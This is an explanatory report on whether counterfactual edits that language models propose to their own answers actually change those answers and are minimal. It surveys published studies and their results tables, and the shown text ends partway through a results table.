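# Counterfactual edits that language models propose to their own answers: whether they work and whether they are minimal

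## What a counterfactual explanation is and what makes one good

A counterfactual explanation explains a model's answer by giving an altered input that would have led the model to a different, specified answer. Suppose a clinician gives a large language model the record of a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 mmHg, and the model rates his risk of heart disease as high. The clinician asks what would have to be different for the model to rate it as low, and the model replies that it would have done so if his systolic blood pressure had been 110 mmHg. This hypothetical exchange comes from *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025).

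The reply is easier to check than most explanations. Anyone with access to the model can change 135 to 110, resubmit the record and read the answer. Finding out whether a smaller change would have been enough is harder, but possible in simple cases.

### The problem and its terms

Write $f$ for the model, treated as a rule that assigns an answer to every input. The original input $x$ is the man's record, and $f(x)$ is "high risk". The edited input $x'$ is the same record with 110 in place of 135. The target answer $y'$ is the different answer that the edit is supposed to produce, here "low risk". The standard problem is then:

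$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

The function $d$ measures how far the edited input is from the original. The condition on the right limits the minimisation to edits that produce the target answer, so the solution is the smallest such edit.

The decision boundary separates inputs to which the model gives one answer from those to which it gives another. As an invented example, suppose that only blood pressure may change, in whole numbers, and that the model answers "high risk" at 126 or above and "low risk" at 125 or below. Three possible replies compare as follows.

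| Proposed pressure | Model's answer | Valid? | Distance from 135 | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | high risk | no | 5 | none defined |
| 125 | low risk | yes | 10 | 0 |
| 110 | low risk | yes | 25 | 15 |

An edit is valid if the model gives the target answer on the edited input. Over a set of edits, validity is the share that are valid. The flip rate is the share that change the model's answer to any other answer. When only two answers are possible, the two rates are equal.

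Closeness is how similar the edited input is to the original. By closeness alone, 130 is the best reply in the table. An edit is minimal if no smaller edit would also have produced the target answer. Of the three replies, only 125 is minimal. Excess distance is how much further a valid edit moves the input than the smallest valid edit would. Exact match is the share of cases in which the model proposes a smallest valid edit.

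Measuring how close an edit is to the original takes only the two inputs, but checking that it is minimal also requires the model's answer to every input closer to the original than the proposed one. Ordinary prose has too many such inputs to test. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) therefore measure closeness, using film reviews and pairs of sentences. They count the edits needed to turn one text into the other, divide by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from one. A second score compares the meanings of the two texts. They state that high scores do not mean an edit is the smallest one possible in natural language. Mayne and colleagues avoid this problem by using small tables of data, for which they can collect the model's answer to every possible input.

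### Closest worlds and refused loans

The demand for small changes comes from the philosophy of conditionals. In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) counts one possible world, meaning a complete way things might have been, as closer to ours than another if it resembles ours more overall. Roughly, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when C is true in the closest worlds where A is true. More exactly, making A and C true together must take "less of a departure from actuality" than making A true without C.

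Lewis did not say how to weigh one kind of similarity against another, and he thought some vagueness should remain. He also did not assume that there is always a single closest world. Several may tie, or there may be an endless series of closer and closer ones. The clinician would face such an endless series if a model answered "low risk" at every pressure strictly below 125 and pressure were measured to unlimited precision, because for any edit that worked, a slightly smaller one would work too.

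Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, applied the idea to automated decisions, in a discussion of the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, and what a person should learn from an algorithm's decision. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells them that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. The general form of their explanations is that a score was returned because certain variables had certain values, and that a different score would have been returned if those variables had had other values and all others had stayed the same. Whereas Lewis's rule is used to work out what follows from a given supposition, Wachter and colleagues start with the outcome and search numerically for the nearest supposition that yields it.

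Counterfactual explanations are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change next time. None of these aims requires describing the algorithm's internal logic, which in a modern neural network can involve millions of variables.

The answer depends heavily on the choice of $d$. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For one student with a grade average of 3.1, an exam score of 39 and a prediction slightly above the mean, they looked for the nearest input that would bring the prediction down to the mean. When they measured distance by summing squared differences, and allowed race only its two real values, the closest one they found had a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. When they instead scaled each difference by that variable's typical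 spread, the grade average stayed at 3.1 and the exam score fell to 34. Grade averages cover a much narrower range than exam scores, so the unscaled sum counted a large drop in grades as a small distance.

The nearest edit is not always the most useful one. It may alter something that the person cannot change, so Wachter and colleagues often prefer to offer several different edits. It may also be meaningless. For example, image classifiers can switch to an entirely different label after pixel changes that a person barely sees, but the edited picture seems to fall just outside the range of real pictures. Wachter and colleagues conclude that it is at least as important for the edited input to be possible as it is for it to be close to the original.

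### Why an edit must both work and be small

If the model had answered the clinician by changing the patient to a 30-year-old woman with a blood pressure of 110 and low cholesterol, it would very probably have rated her as low risk, so the edit would have been valid. But it would have been nearly useless, because the clinician could not have told which of the four changes mattered or whether one alone would have been enough.

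The reply of 110 has a milder form of the same fault. It is true for the invented numbers, but a clinician is likely to take 110 as roughly the point where the rating changes, and may conclude that the patient needs a drop of 25 points when 10 would be enough.

The reply of 130 is worse because it is false. A patient who lowered his pressure to 130 because of it would get the same rating as before. The small size of the edit makes the mistake harder to notice, because 130 looks like a precise report of where the boundary lies. Mayne and colleagues found that the models they tested tended to propose either needlessly large edits that worked or small edits that mostly did not.

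### When the model writes the edit itself

Before chat models, counterfactual edits usually came from outside the model being explained. A search-based generator, for example, is an algorithm that tests candidate edits on that model until one changes its answer, so any edit it returns as a success is already known to be valid.

A self-generated counterfactual, also called a counterfactual self-explanation (SCE), is a counterfactual explanation written by the model whose answer it explains. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) gives an example involving a résumé. Llama 2 answered no when asked whether a candidate with a biology degree suited a senior software engineering post. When asked to change at most five words so that it would answer yes, it replaced the degree with one in computer science. Given the altered résumé in a new session,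 it answered yes. This is a fresh-context test, in which the model classifies the edited input in a session that contains neither its first answer nor the request for an edit.

The method is attractive because the user only has to ask the model for an edit. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) point out in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* that it needs no optimisation and no gradients, the derivatives a search uses to measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. An unconstrained prompt requests any edit that changes the answer, and a minimal prompt requests the smallest such edit.

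But without the search there is no built-in check, so the quality of the edit depends on how well the writer can predict the classifier's answer. The writer and classifier are the same network, and Madsen and colleagues grant that shared weights could, in principle, let the model simulate its own classification while it writes. This would be self-prediction, in which a model predicts its own answer to another input. The prediction could be wrong, and Mayne and colleagues note that standard training never rewards a model for making one.

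A school mathematics problem from Dehghanighobadi and colleagues shows how the forecast can fail. A box starts with 2 pounds of jelly beans. Adding brownies triples the weight, another 2 pounds of jelly beans go in, and adding gummy worms doubles the total. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 16. The researchers then asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, and it changed the first 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, but the model answered 26 when the researchers gave it that problem.

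The edit changed the answer, so it counts towards the flip rate, but it was not valid because the new answer was not the target. Validity depends on the model's answer, not the correct one. If the model had made a different mistake and answered 25, the edit would have been valid, even though 25 is the wrong answer to the edited problem. A simple edit that makes 25 the correct answer was available, which is to change the first filling to 3.5 pounds.

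### Behaviour and internal process

Suppose the model does answer "low risk" at 110. The clinician has learned that, with the rest of the record held fixed, the model's rating changes at some blood pressure between 110 and 135. How much this shows beyond the model's behaviour is disputed.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests which edit inputs and compare outputs measure only self-consistency, the agreement of a model's outputs with one another. Self-consistency is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it reflects the process behind the answer. The model might produce its answers and its explanations by different internal processes, which might not even share parameters. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) defends the tests on the grounds that when changing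 an input changes the output, the experiment shows that the model's reasoning depends on that input in that context.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. A successful edit shows that the answer depends on the edited part of the input, and this dependence is a real property of the process that produced the answer. But many different processes could share that property, and the edit does not show which one the model used. Kalyvas and colleagues likewise accept self-generated counterfactuals as useful evidence of what a model relies on, but not as direct access to its internal reasoning.

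A successful edit also doesn't show whether the facts it left unchanged mattered. In the law school example, the edits for black students changed their race to white, while the edits for white students left race unchanged. The same network produced every prediction, so a white student who saw only his own edit could not have told that race mattered. Lewis's account of causation allows for a related gap, because one event can cause another even when something else would have produced the same result without it. Similarly, high cholesterol might have kept the man's rating at "high risk" after his blood pressure fell, even though blood pressure had driven the first answer.

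The edit is a statement about the model, not the patient. Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual of this kind describes what the decision-maker believes, and they give the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. Even if the model would answer "low risk" at 110, that is no evidence that treatment to 110 would protect the man's heart.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments with edited inputs can test, not an account of internal computation. In one of their cases, the model Gemma 3 misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". A separate AI agent proposed the edits and tried further names. "Upper" and "lower" brought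 the error back, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. Together, these trials support the fairly specific conclusion that names suggesting a range mislead the model. The switch to "a" and "b" alone would not have justified that conclusion.

A working edit does not show that the model used knowledge of itself to write it, because an outside agent could find the same edit. Almost anyone could guess, for example, that replacing "terrible" with "great" will turn a negative review into a positive one. Madsen and colleagues observe that a model would pass the test without self-knowledge if it imitated human judgement well enough both when classifying and when editing.

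To detect self-knowledge, researchers have to compare a model's explanations with an outsider's. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) makes this comparison for self-explanations in general, and finds that a model's own explanations help to predict its behaviour more than explanations from models of other families, even stronger ones. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites a study in which models predicted their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted other models'. The review concludes that a model can have privileged access to its own workings on some tasks, but not universally or reliably.

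## Testing an edit by giving it back to the model

Madsen and colleagues print several complete runs of the test. In one, the model is the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, and the text is a short review of a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly. The reviewer calls the film awful, complains that it seems to be set in America and objects to the hero's Irish accent.

1. The researchers ask the model for the sentiment of the review, and it answers "negative".
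2. In a second session, they show it the review again without its first answer. They ask it to edit the text so that the sentiment is "positive", with as few edits as possible.
3. The model returns an edited review.
4. In a third session, they repeat the original question word for word, with the edited review in place of the old one. The model answers "positive".
5. They compare this answer with the target answer. The two match, so the edit is valid.

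The model rewrote almost every sentence of the review, and the new text calls the film a must-see. The comparison in the last step does not measure how much of the text changed, so a complete rewrite passes as easily as a one-word change.

The new session in step 4 ensures that the model classifies the original and the edited review under the same conditions. Madsen and colleagues point out that if the model could still see the request for a positive review, it might answer "positive" only because of that request. Mayne and colleagues also require the changed answer to come in a new context window. A new session is also closer to how people would use the explanation. For example, when a patient returns with lower blood pressure, the clinician would submit the new record without the old conversation.

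Researchers differ over whether the model should see its first answer while it writes the edit. Madsen and colleagues don't show it the answer. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues ask for the edit as a follow-up in the same conversation, as an ordinary user would. With either design, the model can still answer the edited input in a new session.

### Choices that move the score

The target answer can come from the researcher or from the model. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues draw it at random from the answers the model did not give. For mathematics problems, they add a random whole number from 1 to 10 to the model's answer. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, instead ask for a version of the text that would "flip your assessment" and accept any new answer. They call the resulting score validity, but in this report's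 terms it is a flip rate. When there are more than two possible answers, naming the target makes success by luck less likely, though it also tells the model which answer the edit should produce.

Madsen and colleagues derive the target from the correct answer, so they must discard every input that the model classified wrongly. Suppose the model calls a positive review negative. The target, the opposite of the correct answer, is then also "negative", so the model can pass by returning the text unchanged. Madsen and colleagues warn that the inputs left after discarding may be unevenly spread over the classes and that results will be harder to compare in later studies. Discarding also leaves out the wrong answers, which are often the ones a user most wants explained. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues take the target from the model's own answer, so they don't need to discard these inputs.

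Some requests produce no usable edit. The model may refuse, or return only a punctuation mark or a fragment much shorter than the original. If researchers drop these cases before computing validity, a model that rarely produces an edit can look better than it is. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, produced an edit for 16% of the yes-or-no decisions in one dataset used by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues. Its validity there was 37%, which can only be a share of the edits it produced, and amounts to about 6% of all the decisions. On a dataset of 500 census records, the same model produced an edit in 0.2% of cases, which is a single edit, so its 0% validity there is almost no evidence of how well its edits work.

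An edit can also write the desired answer into the text. Suppose Llama 2 had only added the sentence "My verdict is positive." to the Ned Kelly review. If it then answered "positive", the edit would be valid and very close to the original. The user would learn that the model follows a stated verdict, but nothing about how it weighs the complaints in the review. Researchers can search edits for the names of the answers, or limit what the model may change. The tables that Mayne and colleagues use have no free text where a model could add such a sentence.

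Whether this kind of edit is a cheat depends on the task. bAbI, one of the datasets Madsen and colleagues used, consists of simple artificial stories with questions about where someone is. A human reader needs only two words from the story to answer, the person and the place. Replacing the old place with the target answer is the right edit, because the story is supposed to contain the answer.

Randomness in the model's output can also change an answer, except at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely continuation. Madsen and colleagues ran their tests once, with a fixed random seed and a low temperature of 0.1. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues used temperatures of 0 and 0.5. At higher temperatures, some answers would change even if the input did not. Researchers could measure how many by resubmitting the unedited inputs.

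### Which model should judge the edit

In a test of self-explanation, the model that wrote the edit has to classify it, because the edit is a claim about that model's behaviour. Counterfactual data augmentation has a different requirement, which should not be carried over to this test. In that work, researchers add edited texts to a training set to make a classifier more robust. Each edited text needs a correct label, so the edit must change the true answer, not just a model's answer.

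In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked which model should check edits made for this second purpose. Five models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote edits for news articles, film reviews and pairs of sentences. Fifteen models then judged whether the label had changed, and 90 people labelled a sample of 45 edits for each combination of writing model, editing method and dataset.

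The measured success rate depended heavily on the judge. People judged that 80% of one set of Qwen2.5 7B's edits to news articles had changed the topic. The rate was about 60% when Qwen2.5 7B itself was the judge, and about 35% with a version of the older classifier BERT trained on the same dataset. The two models' rates are calculated from the published differences between people and judges, assuming that each difference is the people's rate minus the model's. The paper describes the reverse subtraction, but that would put some rates above 100%.

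The judges sometimes overcounted successful edits and sometimes undercounted them. On film reviews, for example, Qwen2.5 7B counted about 86% of its own edits as successful, while people counted 62%. Wang and colleagues scored each type of judge by dividing the number of times it came closest to the human figures by the number of times it was furthest from them. Models from an unrelated family with no extra training on the dataset did best, scoring 2.17. Unrelated models with such training scored 0.54, even though they were generally the most accurate at the underlying classification task. The best judges still differed from people by 22.78 percentage points on average. The human figures were also somewhat uncertain, because the annotators agreed moderately, at 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

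An independent judge is therefore a reasonable choice for building training data, but it cannot test whether a self-explanation is accurate. If the clinician's model predicts that it would rate a pressure of 110 as low risk, another model's rating of the same record cannot show whether that prediction is correct. Wang and colleagues draw the same distinction in a footnote.

Their score also shares the problem with misclassified inputs. It counts an edit as a success whenever the judge's answer to the edited text differs from the correct label of the original. If the judge had already misclassified the original, an edit that changed nothing would count as a success.

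### Film reviews, stories and food recalls

Madsen and colleagues say they were the first to apply such checks successfully to the counterfactuals that language models write about themselves. They tested two sizes each of Llama 2 and Falcon, along with Mistral 7B. Besides bAbI, the tasks were IMDB, where the model classifies film reviews by sentiment; MCTest, where it answers multiple-choice questions about short stories; and RTE, where it decides whether one text follows from another. The model could edit only the main text, not the question, the answer options or the second text of each pair.

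To see whether the wording of the request mattered, they tested six prompt patterns on the largest Llama 2. They either named the target in the request or asked for the opposite of the current answer. They phrased each request in three ways, referring to the sentiment itself, to how "you" would classify the text, or to how "a human" would classify it.

Llama 2 and Mistral succeeded consistently only on the film reviews, and Falcon did badly throughout. The failures on bAbI are striking because the edit needed there is so simple. The form of the request made little difference, except on the two multiple-choice tasks, where it mattered whether the researchers named the target because several answers were acceptable if they didn't. Llama 2 did about equally well when asked about its own classification and about a human's. This fits the suspicion that it relied on general patterns in how positive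 reviews sound, but does not prove it, because the two classifications may have agreed.

Madsen and colleagues treat failures more cautiously than successes. If an edit fails, another prompt or another sample might have worked, so the failure does not show that the model cannot explain itself. They still consider even one failing prompt pattern a serious problem, because an ordinary user will type a single request and may well believe the reply.

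The wording of the request did affect what the edits looked like. When asked for the opposite sentiment, Llama 2 kept most of the Ned Kelly review's structure but reversed nearly everything in it. The important story became unimportant, the film became fantastic, and Australia and America changed places. The edited review passed the test, but the result doesn't show whether the setting and the accent influenced the first answer.

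Randl and colleagues added results for a task where everyday judgement helps less. They tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 1.1 and Meta's Llama 3 8B. One task was to sort 200 titles of official food recalls into six hazard types, such as biological contamination, allergens or foreign bodies. The other was to label 200 film review excerpts, each one to three sentences long, as positive or negative. When requesting an edit, they asked the model to change as few words as possible.

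| Task | Model | Flip rate | Similarity of successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food recalls | Gemma 2B | 11% | 0.95 |
| Food recalls | Gemma 7B | 41% | 0.94 |
| Food recalls | Llama 3 8B | 29% | 0.97 |
| Film reviews | Gemma 2B | 39% | 0.53 |
| Film reviews | Gemma 7B | 95% | 0.67 |
| Film reviews | Llama 3 8B | 94% | 0.85 |

Similarity here is the share of word pieces that match in order between the two texts, so identical texts score 1. The average covers only edits that changed the answer, so Gemma 2B's similarity of 0.95 on food recalls comes from about 22 of the 200 titles. The recall titles average only 95 characters and usually contain one or two words that name the hazard, so a successful edit can be very small.

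In the failed edits to the recall titles, all three models could pick out the important words but often did not replace them with anything that would change the classification. Both Gemma models tended to put the word "salmonella" in bold type without replacing it. Llama 3 replaced it with "e. coli", which is another biological hazard. Randl and colleagues suggest that naming the new class in the request could help. Here, asking for a title that the model would classify under allergens would at least have made clear that another bacterium would not work.

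The models also classified the recalls poorly. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 for perfect classification, ranged from 0.30 to 0.36, compared with 0.89 to 0.95 on the reviews. This may have contributed to the low flip rates, because a model that classifies titles erratically may not change its answer after an edit that would change a food inspector's.

In *Mind the Gap*, a longer journal version, Randl and colleagues (2025) again found that the edits do not always change the answer, this time with models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their remedy is to have the model write several candidates at a high temperature and keep one that passes the test. They also give a formula for how many tries to expect. A simple version assumes that each try works independently with probability $p$, so the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$. With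 $p = 0.29$, nine tries give a chance of about 95%, and with $p = 0.11$, it takes 26 tries to reach the same chance.

Real inputs are less regular than this. A success rate of 29% over many texts may combine some texts on which the model almost always succeeds with others on which it almost never does. Even so, Randl and colleagues report that their method was on average 16 times faster than SHAP, a standard technique that estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the output. The edits their method returns are valid because they have been checked, so their validity is no longer evidence that the model can predict its own answers.

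### Seven models on six tasks

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues ran a broader test, with a named target answer in every case. They used seven open models from 2024 and early 2025: two sizes each of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (referred to below as the R1 distillation).

Two of the six datasets concern decisions about people. DiscrimEval has 70 hypothetical cases with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether to grant someone a loan. The researchers made the person a 20-year-old white woman in all of them. FolkTexts describes people from US census data, and the model predicts whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. Two others concern sentiment. SST2 contains single sentences from film reviews, and Twitter Financial News contains tweets that the model labels bearish, bullish or neutral. In MGNLI the model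 decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

The table shows validity in the fresh-context test at temperature 0, for edits the model made without being asked to keep them small. The number in brackets is the average edit distance of the valid edits, as a percentage of the length of the longer text.

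| Model | DiscrimEval | FolkTexts | Twitter | SST2 | MGNLI | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 33 (61) | 6 (69) | 65 (57) | 42 (80) | 61 (41) | 4 (7) |
| Llama 70B | 90 (30) | 67 (9) | 88 (48) | 94 (42) | 87 (38) | 13 (5) |
| Mistral 7B | 86 (32) | 68 (32) | 82 (45) | 84 (76) | 58 (29) | 6 (5) |
| Mistral 24B | 84 (14) | 53 (5) | 82 (34) | 98 (48) | 84 (34) | 0 (none) |
| Gemma 9B | 37 (27) | 0 (none) | 86 (42) | 98 (59) | 91 (45) | 2 (79) |
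| Gemma 27B | 84 (23) | 100 (14) | 75 (51) | 99 (72) | 23 (40) | 6 (5) |
| R1 distillation | 84 (30) | 34 (12) | 77 (35) | 92 (49) | 72 (34) | 3 (29) |

Validity exceeded 90% for five of the seven models on SST2, but no model exceeded 13% on GSM8K. Results on the other tasks varied widely across models. On the census records, for example, validity was 100% for Gemma 27B and 34% for the R1 distillation. Gemma 27B's validity on MGNLI was only 23%. A user could not have inferred a model's reliability on one task from its reliability on another.

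The edit distances vary as much as the validity figures. On DiscrimEval, Llama 8B changed far more of the text than Mistral 24B in its valid edits and still had much lower validity. Comparisons between tasks are less informative because the texts differ in length. Replacing half of a one-sentence review takes only a few words, while an edit that changes the answer for a long census description may alter only a few per cent of it. A few of the averages come from almost no data, such as the 79% distance for Gemma 9B on GSM8K, which is based on about one valid edit. Even a low distance does not establish that an edit was minimal.

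Some of the gap between SST2 and GSM8K comes from the number of possible answers. SST2 has only two, so any edit that changes the model's answer is valid. On GSM8K, the edit must lead the model to one particular whole number, and an answer that is off by one counts as a failure. The rest comes from how hard the edits are to write. Most people agree on what makes a film review positive, and most of a model's training texts reflect that agreement. To edit a mathematics problem, the model must work backwards from the target answer to quantities that produce it.

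The jelly-bean problem shows the difficulty. If $a$ is the weight of the first filling in pounds, the final weight is:

$$T = 2(3a + 2) = 6a + 4$$

Each extra pound in the first filling adds 6 to the total, so whole-pound fillings give 16, 22 or 28, but not the target of 25. Changing the second filling would also require a fraction of a pound, because the final doubling makes any whole number even and 25 is odd. The researchers set the target by adding 9 to the model's first answer, and a random target may not fit the structure of the problem.

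Llama 70B made two mistakes here. It wrote a problem whose correct answer was 22, and then it answered 26. Barring coincidence, an edit to a mathematics problem is valid only if the model gets both steps right. If a hypothetical model wrote a correct edit 40% of the time and solved the edited problem 40% of the time, and the two were independent, only 16% of its edits would be valid.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues asked for the final answer alone, without written working, which makes multi-step arithmetic harder. The low scores on GSM8K therefore partly reflect the models' ability to do such arithmetic without writing out the steps, and do not show how well the models understood their own behaviour. A model that is better at arithmetic could score much higher without having learned anything about itself. Whatever the cause, a model that says "my answer would be 25" and then answers 26 has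 given the user a false explanation.

The figures come from the paper's first version (February 2025). When Dehghanighobadi and colleagues published the paper at a conference that November, they kept the conclusion that the models' answers often disagree with their own counterfactuals.

### When the earlier conversation stays in view

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also had each model classify the same edited inputs in the session where it had produced them, with its first answer and the request for the edit still in context. The table compares the percentage of edits that were valid in the original session and in a new one, for the mathematics problems and the film reviews.

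| Model | GSM8K, new session | GSM8K, same conversation | SST2, new session | SST2, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4 | 17 | 42 | 32 |
| Llama 70B | 13 | 61 | 94 | 86 |
| Mistral 7B | 6 | 52 | 84 | 82 |
| Mistral 24B | 0 | 86 | 98 | 99 |
| Gemma 9B | 2 | 21 | 98 | 100 |
| Gemma 27B | 6 | 85 | 99 | 99 |
| R1 distillation | 3 | 54 | 92 | 54 |

On GSM8K, every model scored higher with the conversation in view. Mistral 24B went from 0% to 86% on the same edited problems. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues take such changes as a sign of flaws in the models' internal reasoning, because information that should be irrelevant altered the answers. A simpler explanation is that the models repeated the target number, which was in the conversation. Under either explanation, the 86% is not evidence that the edits worked, because Mistral 24B never gave the target answer when it saw only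 the edited problem.

Including the conversation could also lower the score. The R1 distillation's score fell from 92% to 54% on SST2, and both Llama models did worse with the conversation on four of the six tasks. Over all 42 combinations of model and task, validity rose in 25, fell in 13 and stayed the same in four. It may have fallen because the conversation also included the models' first answers, which some models tended to repeat. The experiment did not separate the effect of the first answer from that of the request. Researchers could do so by removing one at a time.

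Because continuing the conversation can raise scores on some tasks and lower them on others, no fixed correction can convert those scores into fresh-context scores. If a user checks an edit by asking "and what would you say now?" in the same chat, the edit may seem to work when it doesn't, or seem to fail when it works, depending on the task.

### Asking for the decisive words first

The prompt behind these figures did not limit how much the models could change. In a second experiment, Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tried to keep the edits small. They first asked the model which parts of the input had led to its answer, then told it to change only those parts until the answer became the target.

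The extra step had mixed effects on validity, and in some cases lowered it considerably. For Llama 70B on DiscrimEval, validity fell from 90% to 47%. The restriction may explain this, because a model that names the wrong parts, or only some of the right ones, has ruled out the edits that would have worked. Naming the right words doesn't guarantee a valid edit either. In the food recalls, Llama 3 correctly identified "salmonella" but replaced it with another bacterium.

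## The trade-off between edits that work and edits that are small

Edit distance measures how much of a text changed, not how much had to change. In one example, Kalyvas and colleagues asked the model for minimal changes that would turn its classification of "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" from negative to positive. The model changed the sentence to say that the movie was "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", and it classified that version as positive. The edit was valid, but it replaced or deleted seven of the sentence's eleven words.

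When first asked which words had decided its answer, the model wrote that the movie was "engaging, enjoyable, and managed to engage the audience". This version was also classified as positive and needs only three replacements, so the seven-word edit was not minimal.

Finding one smaller edit that works is enough to show that an edit isn't minimal. But to confirm that three replacements were necessary here, someone would have to try every way of replacing one or two of the eleven words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are about 5.5 billion such texts, not counting insertions and deletions.

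Finding the smallest edit that works is hard for other kinds of model too. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews proofs about finding the smallest edit that changes a classifier's answer. The problem is NP-hard for combinations of models and for most kinds of single model, which means that there is very probably no fast method that works in every case. The exceptions include decision trees and monotonic classifiers, whose output moves in only one direction as a feature increases. In some settings, even getting close to the smallest edit is hard. Most existing methods therefore return an edit that works but isn't guaranteed to be the smallest.

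These results apply to the worst case as inputs grow. If there are only a couple of thousand possible inputs, a computer can check them all.

### Three tables with every possible input

Mayne and colleagues built three tables of this size. They took two to four features from real datasets, limited each feature to a short list of values, and made one row for every combination of values.

| Table | Features and allowed values | Rows | Question to the model |
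|---|---|---|---|
| Income | age (17 to 96), education (24 levels) | 1,920 | Does this person earn more than $50,000 a year? |
| House prices | area (500 to 10,000 sq ft in steps of 500), bedrooms (1 to 5), bathrooms (1 to 4), floors (1 to 4) | 1,600 | Does this house cost more than $1,500,000? |
| Heart disease | age (11 values), sex, systolic blood pressure (8 values), total cholesterol (11 values) | 1,936 | Does this patient have heart disease? |

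A template turns each row of the table into a short English description, such as a list giving a house's area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The model receives this description instead of the table.

1. The researchers show the model every row, each in its own session, and record its answers. Together these answers reveal the whole decision boundary.
2. Continuing from each answer, they ask the model to revise the row so that its answer would have been the other one. They list the values that each feature may take, so the edited input should be another row of the same table.
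3. They look up the answer that the model already gave to that row. If it is the target answer, the edit is valid.

The lookup serves as a fresh-context test because the model gave the recorded answer in a session that contained neither the original row nor the request for an edit. It is slightly less reliable for o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The researchers ran the other models at temperature 0, but o3 has a fixed temperature of 1, so it might have answered differently if asked again about some rows near the boundary.

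As in any test of validity, it doesn't matter whether the model is right about incomes or house prices.

Mayne and colleagues tested seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two distillations of DeepSeek-R1 (32B and 70B), Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. They requested nearly 11,000 edits from each model, covering every row under both the unconstrained and the minimal prompt. In the minimal prompt, they told the model that the revision should "fall just the other side of your internal decision boundary" and explained how they would measure distance, so a model could not fail merely because it measured size differently.

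### Measuring how far an edit overshoots

The measure is Gower's distance. For each feature, take the difference between the two values and divide it by the feature's full range, then average over the $p$ features:

$$d(x, x') = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\max_k - \min_k}$$

$x_k$ is the value of feature $k$ in the original row, $x'_k$ is its value in the edited row, and $\max_k$ and $\min_k$ are the largest and smallest values of that feature in the table. The value for education is its position in the list of 24 levels, and a change of sex counts as 1 before averaging. The distance is 0 for identical rows and 1 for rows that differ as much as possible in every feature.

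Let $x^*$ be a smallest valid edit of $x$, which the researchers can read off from the recorded answers. The excess distance of a valid edit $x'$ is

$$ED = d(x, x') - d(x, x^*)$$

Mayne and colleagues average this over the valid edits. For exact match, the denominator is all rows, including those with invalid edits:

$$EM = \frac{\text{number of rows with } f(x') = y' \text{ and } d(x, x') = d(x, x^*)}{\text{number of rows}}$$

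If several valid edits tie for smallest, any of them counts.

For example, suppose the model puts a 3,000 sq ft house with 3 bedrooms, 2 bathrooms and 1 floor below $1,500,000, and its answer switches to "above" at 5,000 sq ft if only the area changes. This boundary is invented, but the ranges are those of the real table.

| Proposed house | Distance from the original | Valid? | Excess distance |
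|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 sq ft, rest unchanged | 0.013 | no | none defined |
| 5,000 sq ft, rest unchanged | 0.053 | yes | 0 |
| 10,000 sq ft, 5 bedrooms, 4 bathrooms, 4 floors | 0.726 | yes | 0.673 |

For the edit to 5,000 sq ft, the area changes by 2,000 out of a range of 9,500, which is 0.211. The other three features add nothing, so the average over the four is 0.053. For the largest house in the table, the four terms are 0.737, 0.5, 0.667 and 1, and their average is 0.726.

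The edit to 5,000 sq ft is minimal whatever the model answers for houses with more rooms. Adding a bedroom is an edit of size 0.0625, and adding a bathroom or floor is one of size 0.083, so every edit smaller than the one to 5,000 sq ft changes only the area. There are six of these, three that increase the area and three that decrease it, so six checks are enough to establish that the edit is minimal, whereas the film review would have needed billions.

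This choice of distance also determines how changes to different features compare. In the house table, adding one bathroom counts as much as adding about 3,170 square feet. In the income table, one step of education counts as much as about three and a half years of age. A buyer or an employee might weigh these changes quite differently.

### What happened under the two prompts

The table gives averages over the seven models, calculated from the full results of Mayne and colleagues.

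| Table | Prompt | Validity | Mean excess distance | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | unconstrained | 97.1% | 0.127 | 8.5% |
| Income | minimal | 36.3% | 0.019 | 18.1% |
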